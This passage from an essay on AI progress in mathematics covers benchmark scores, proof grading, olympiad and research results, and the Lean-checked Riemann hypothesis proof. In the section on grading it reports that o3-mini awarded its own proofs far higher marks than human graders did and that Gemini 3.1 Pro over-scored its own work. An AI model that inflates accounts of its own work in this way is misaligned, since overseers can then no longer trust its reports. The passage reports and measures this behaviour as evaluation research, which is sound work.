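| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MathArena, 2026 | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | MathArena, 2026 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
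| GPT-5.5 | MathArena, 2026 | 92.3% | 98.2% |

The IMO-Bench proof scores in the table are for the advanced set. The two columns use different problems, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure faulty reasoning. The models' rankings are more informative. In 2025, o4-mini beat GPT-5 on answers but did much worse on proofs. Gemini Deep Think led by a wide margin on proofs, but Luong and colleagues work at Google and used these benchmarks to develop it, which may have helped.

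By 2026, the best models no longer did worse on proofs than on final-answer problems. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just below 5% on it. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% (40 of 42 points) on the 2026 contest.

### How far to trust the marks

Early attempts to have models mark proofs went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem. It awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human markers gave the same proofs 0.9.

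MathArena graded proofs more carefully in 2026. Three models marked each USAMO proof and reconsidered their marks if these differed, and the lowest mark counted. People then reviewed every solution, though they relied more on the models for the two geometry problems, where some proofs contained pages of algebra. GPT-5.4's score was 95.2% both before and after the human review. Individual models were less reliable graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after human review.

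Human markers don't always agree either. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two people mark the 48 results. The two markers gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO is only about 1.3 points out of 42, so it means very little. Disagreements of this size can't explain the rise from 5% to 95% in a year.

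### Olympiad results, official and unofficial

The best-known results are from the IMO, but different groups marked them in different ways. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's IMO entry as a general-purpose reasoning model.

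Even when an AI's answers were officially marked, it hadn't taken part under contest rules. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that no formal rules governed AI participation and that it was unclear what an "official" certificate meant. One concern was transparency, because contestants' marks are published even when they score zero, while a company can withhold a poor result.

The 2025 results still show unusual reliability. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* notes that the gold-medal systems all solved the three IMO problems it places at level 7 on a difficulty scale, with one attempt each. Publicly available models at the time could solve such problems, but not every time.

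Two outside researchers also tried to reproduce the result by having Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly draft, check and improve its solutions, and they reported solving five of the six problems. A critic in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* objected that they hadn't published the details of these extra steps. When Luong and colleagues had experts mark the same method's answers to their advanced proof problems, it scored 24.8%, above the 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone but still below gold-medal level.

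In unofficial runs in 2026, publicly available models matched the full marks of the Huawei and Xiaohongshu systems. Cline, a company that makes coding tools, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 and that other groups got the same result. The threshold for gold that year was 29. Cline had two models mark the proofs and a third settle disagreements, without telling them which model had written each proof. A perfect score from model markers alone is still weaker evidence than one from the IMO's own markers.

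One of the best official comparisons with people comes from the Putnam, a proof contest for very strong American and Canadian undergraduates. The organisers let MathArena submit solutions to the 2025 problems, and the contest's graders marked them by the same rules as the students' work. A DeepSeek model, running inside a system that checks and revises proofs, scored 86%. Dekoninck and colleagues say this would have put it among the top three contestants. The graders knew a model had written the solutions, so they had reason to look closely.

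### From contests to research

Research problems go further beyond MATH, but many tests of them still grade by final answer. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. Luong and colleagues warn that matching final answers isn't entirely reliable even on FrontierMath, because a model may be good at guessing.

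MathArena therefore tests research mathematics with three tests based on recent papers. Models give final answers in the first, are told to prove false claims in the second, and write computer-checked proofs in Lean in the third. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5% on the final answers but only 35.8% on the Lean proofs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led on Lean with 47.2%, despite a lower score on final answers. Correct answers are thus a poor guide to how often a model can produce a proof that a computer will accept. But low Lean scores don't mean that the remaining answers were guesses, because writing Lean is a separate skill.

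The test with false claims shows how much has changed since the 2025 USAMO. In 168 responses on the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It recognised the statement as false in 77 responses and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. It also presented all 13 of its wrong final answers as guesses. Other models are less dependable, and no open-weight model scores above 66.7%, the score a model would get by always declining to give a proof.

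Expert marking of research proofs is slow. The second round of First Proof used paid experts, and one of its organisers told Scientific American that marking AI solutions is "painful, thankless" work. The first round was less tightly controlled, and for some problems OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

With a proof in Lean, readers don't have to trust a marker's reading of the argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The day after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians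 announced that they had verified all the steps with several checking programs.

The simple compounding model fails badly when a solver can check its work, as the length of this proof shows. If errors on each line were independent, even a 50% chance of getting all 17 million lines right would require an error rate below about one in 24 million lines. A person or model using Lean doesn't need to be that reliable, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the solver can retry each one until it passes.

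The proof is strong evidence that a model can contribute to a very long, valid argument, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge reports directing the search, which began with an easier version of the problem and moved to a setting where two ideas might be combined. Claude made one crucial late suggestion.

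A proof can also be valid even if people can't follow it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Fields medallists had warned of something similar in September, that a problem could be solved without the understanding that used to come with a solution.

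### Whether the early gaps on MATH predicted this

Almost nothing in the MATH scores of 2021 to 2023 indicated that these results were coming. GPT-2's 6.9% and GPT-4's 47.7% were fair measures of how often those models reached the right answer, but the gap between them and the human scores was not a lasting limit on what language models could do. About three years after GPT-4 trailed the six students' mean by 24 points, a model wrote nearly perfect proofs on the USAMO.

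High MATH scores also overstated how well models could do competition mathematics. In late 2024, o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, but a few months later o1-pro scored about 3% on the USAMO, which requires written proofs. Models then improved sharply at writing proofs. MATH scores could not have been used to predict this improvement because they were already close to the maximum.

Compounding across steps may partly explain why the early gaps were a poor guide to later progress. If small gains per step produce large gains per problem, a model that fails most long problems may be quite close to solving most of them. A low score on a new, harder test would then be weak evidence of a lasting limit. But compounding can't be the full explanation, because the models that failed the 2025 USAMO already calculated well and mostly failed at logic.

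Models that do well on one final-answer test tend to do well on another. Among 28 models tested on both MathArena's final-answer research questions and FrontierMath's Tier 4, the scores had a correlation of 0.95. This correlation doesn't show how soon models will improve, or whether their proofs will be as good as their answers.

### Easy tasks that models still fail

For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote short tasks that people should find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, sorting a list or doing simple sums. The final benchmark has 136 groups, each with one original prompt and three close variants. Each model attempted every prompt six times, without tools.

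Four people tried each original prompt with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Their accuracy on the 136 retained prompts was 90.8%. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts. The table shows ten of the 18 models. Its last two columns give each model's estimated chance of getting all 16 attempts at a group of prompts right, with four attempts per prompt.

| Model | Single attempts | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematical and algorithmic tasks |
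|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% |

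The way the prompts were selected favours people. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least three of the four people had solved it, so the human average couldn't have been below 75%. People scored 80.3% across all 315 candidate prompts. At least one model on a panel also had to fail each prompt, though most of the models in the final test came out after the prompts were written. Models would probably do better on a random sample of easy tasks.

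Few of the failures involve mathematics, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. People and models also tend to find different tasks hard. Among the candidate prompts, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, at 76%, while the 18 models averaged 98% on such tasks among the retained prompts. The two percentages come from different sets of prompts, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Eight of the 40 groups in the mathematical and algorithmic category are about arithmetic or quantity, and the rest involve tasks such as sorting or editing text.

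Some mistakes resemble those that models make on altered MATH problems. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the changed one, or answered as if a false premise were true. A model that can write a good olympiad proof can still misread an easy riddle in this way.

Requiring all 16 attempts to be right is a much stricter standard than the one behind the human score of 90.8%, which comes from single attempts at the original prompts. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each attempt right would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People probably repeat some of their mistakes, as models do, which would raise this figure. Kelly and colleagues showed that models are inconsistent on easy tasks, but they didn't test people repeatedly, so their results don't show that people are more consistent.
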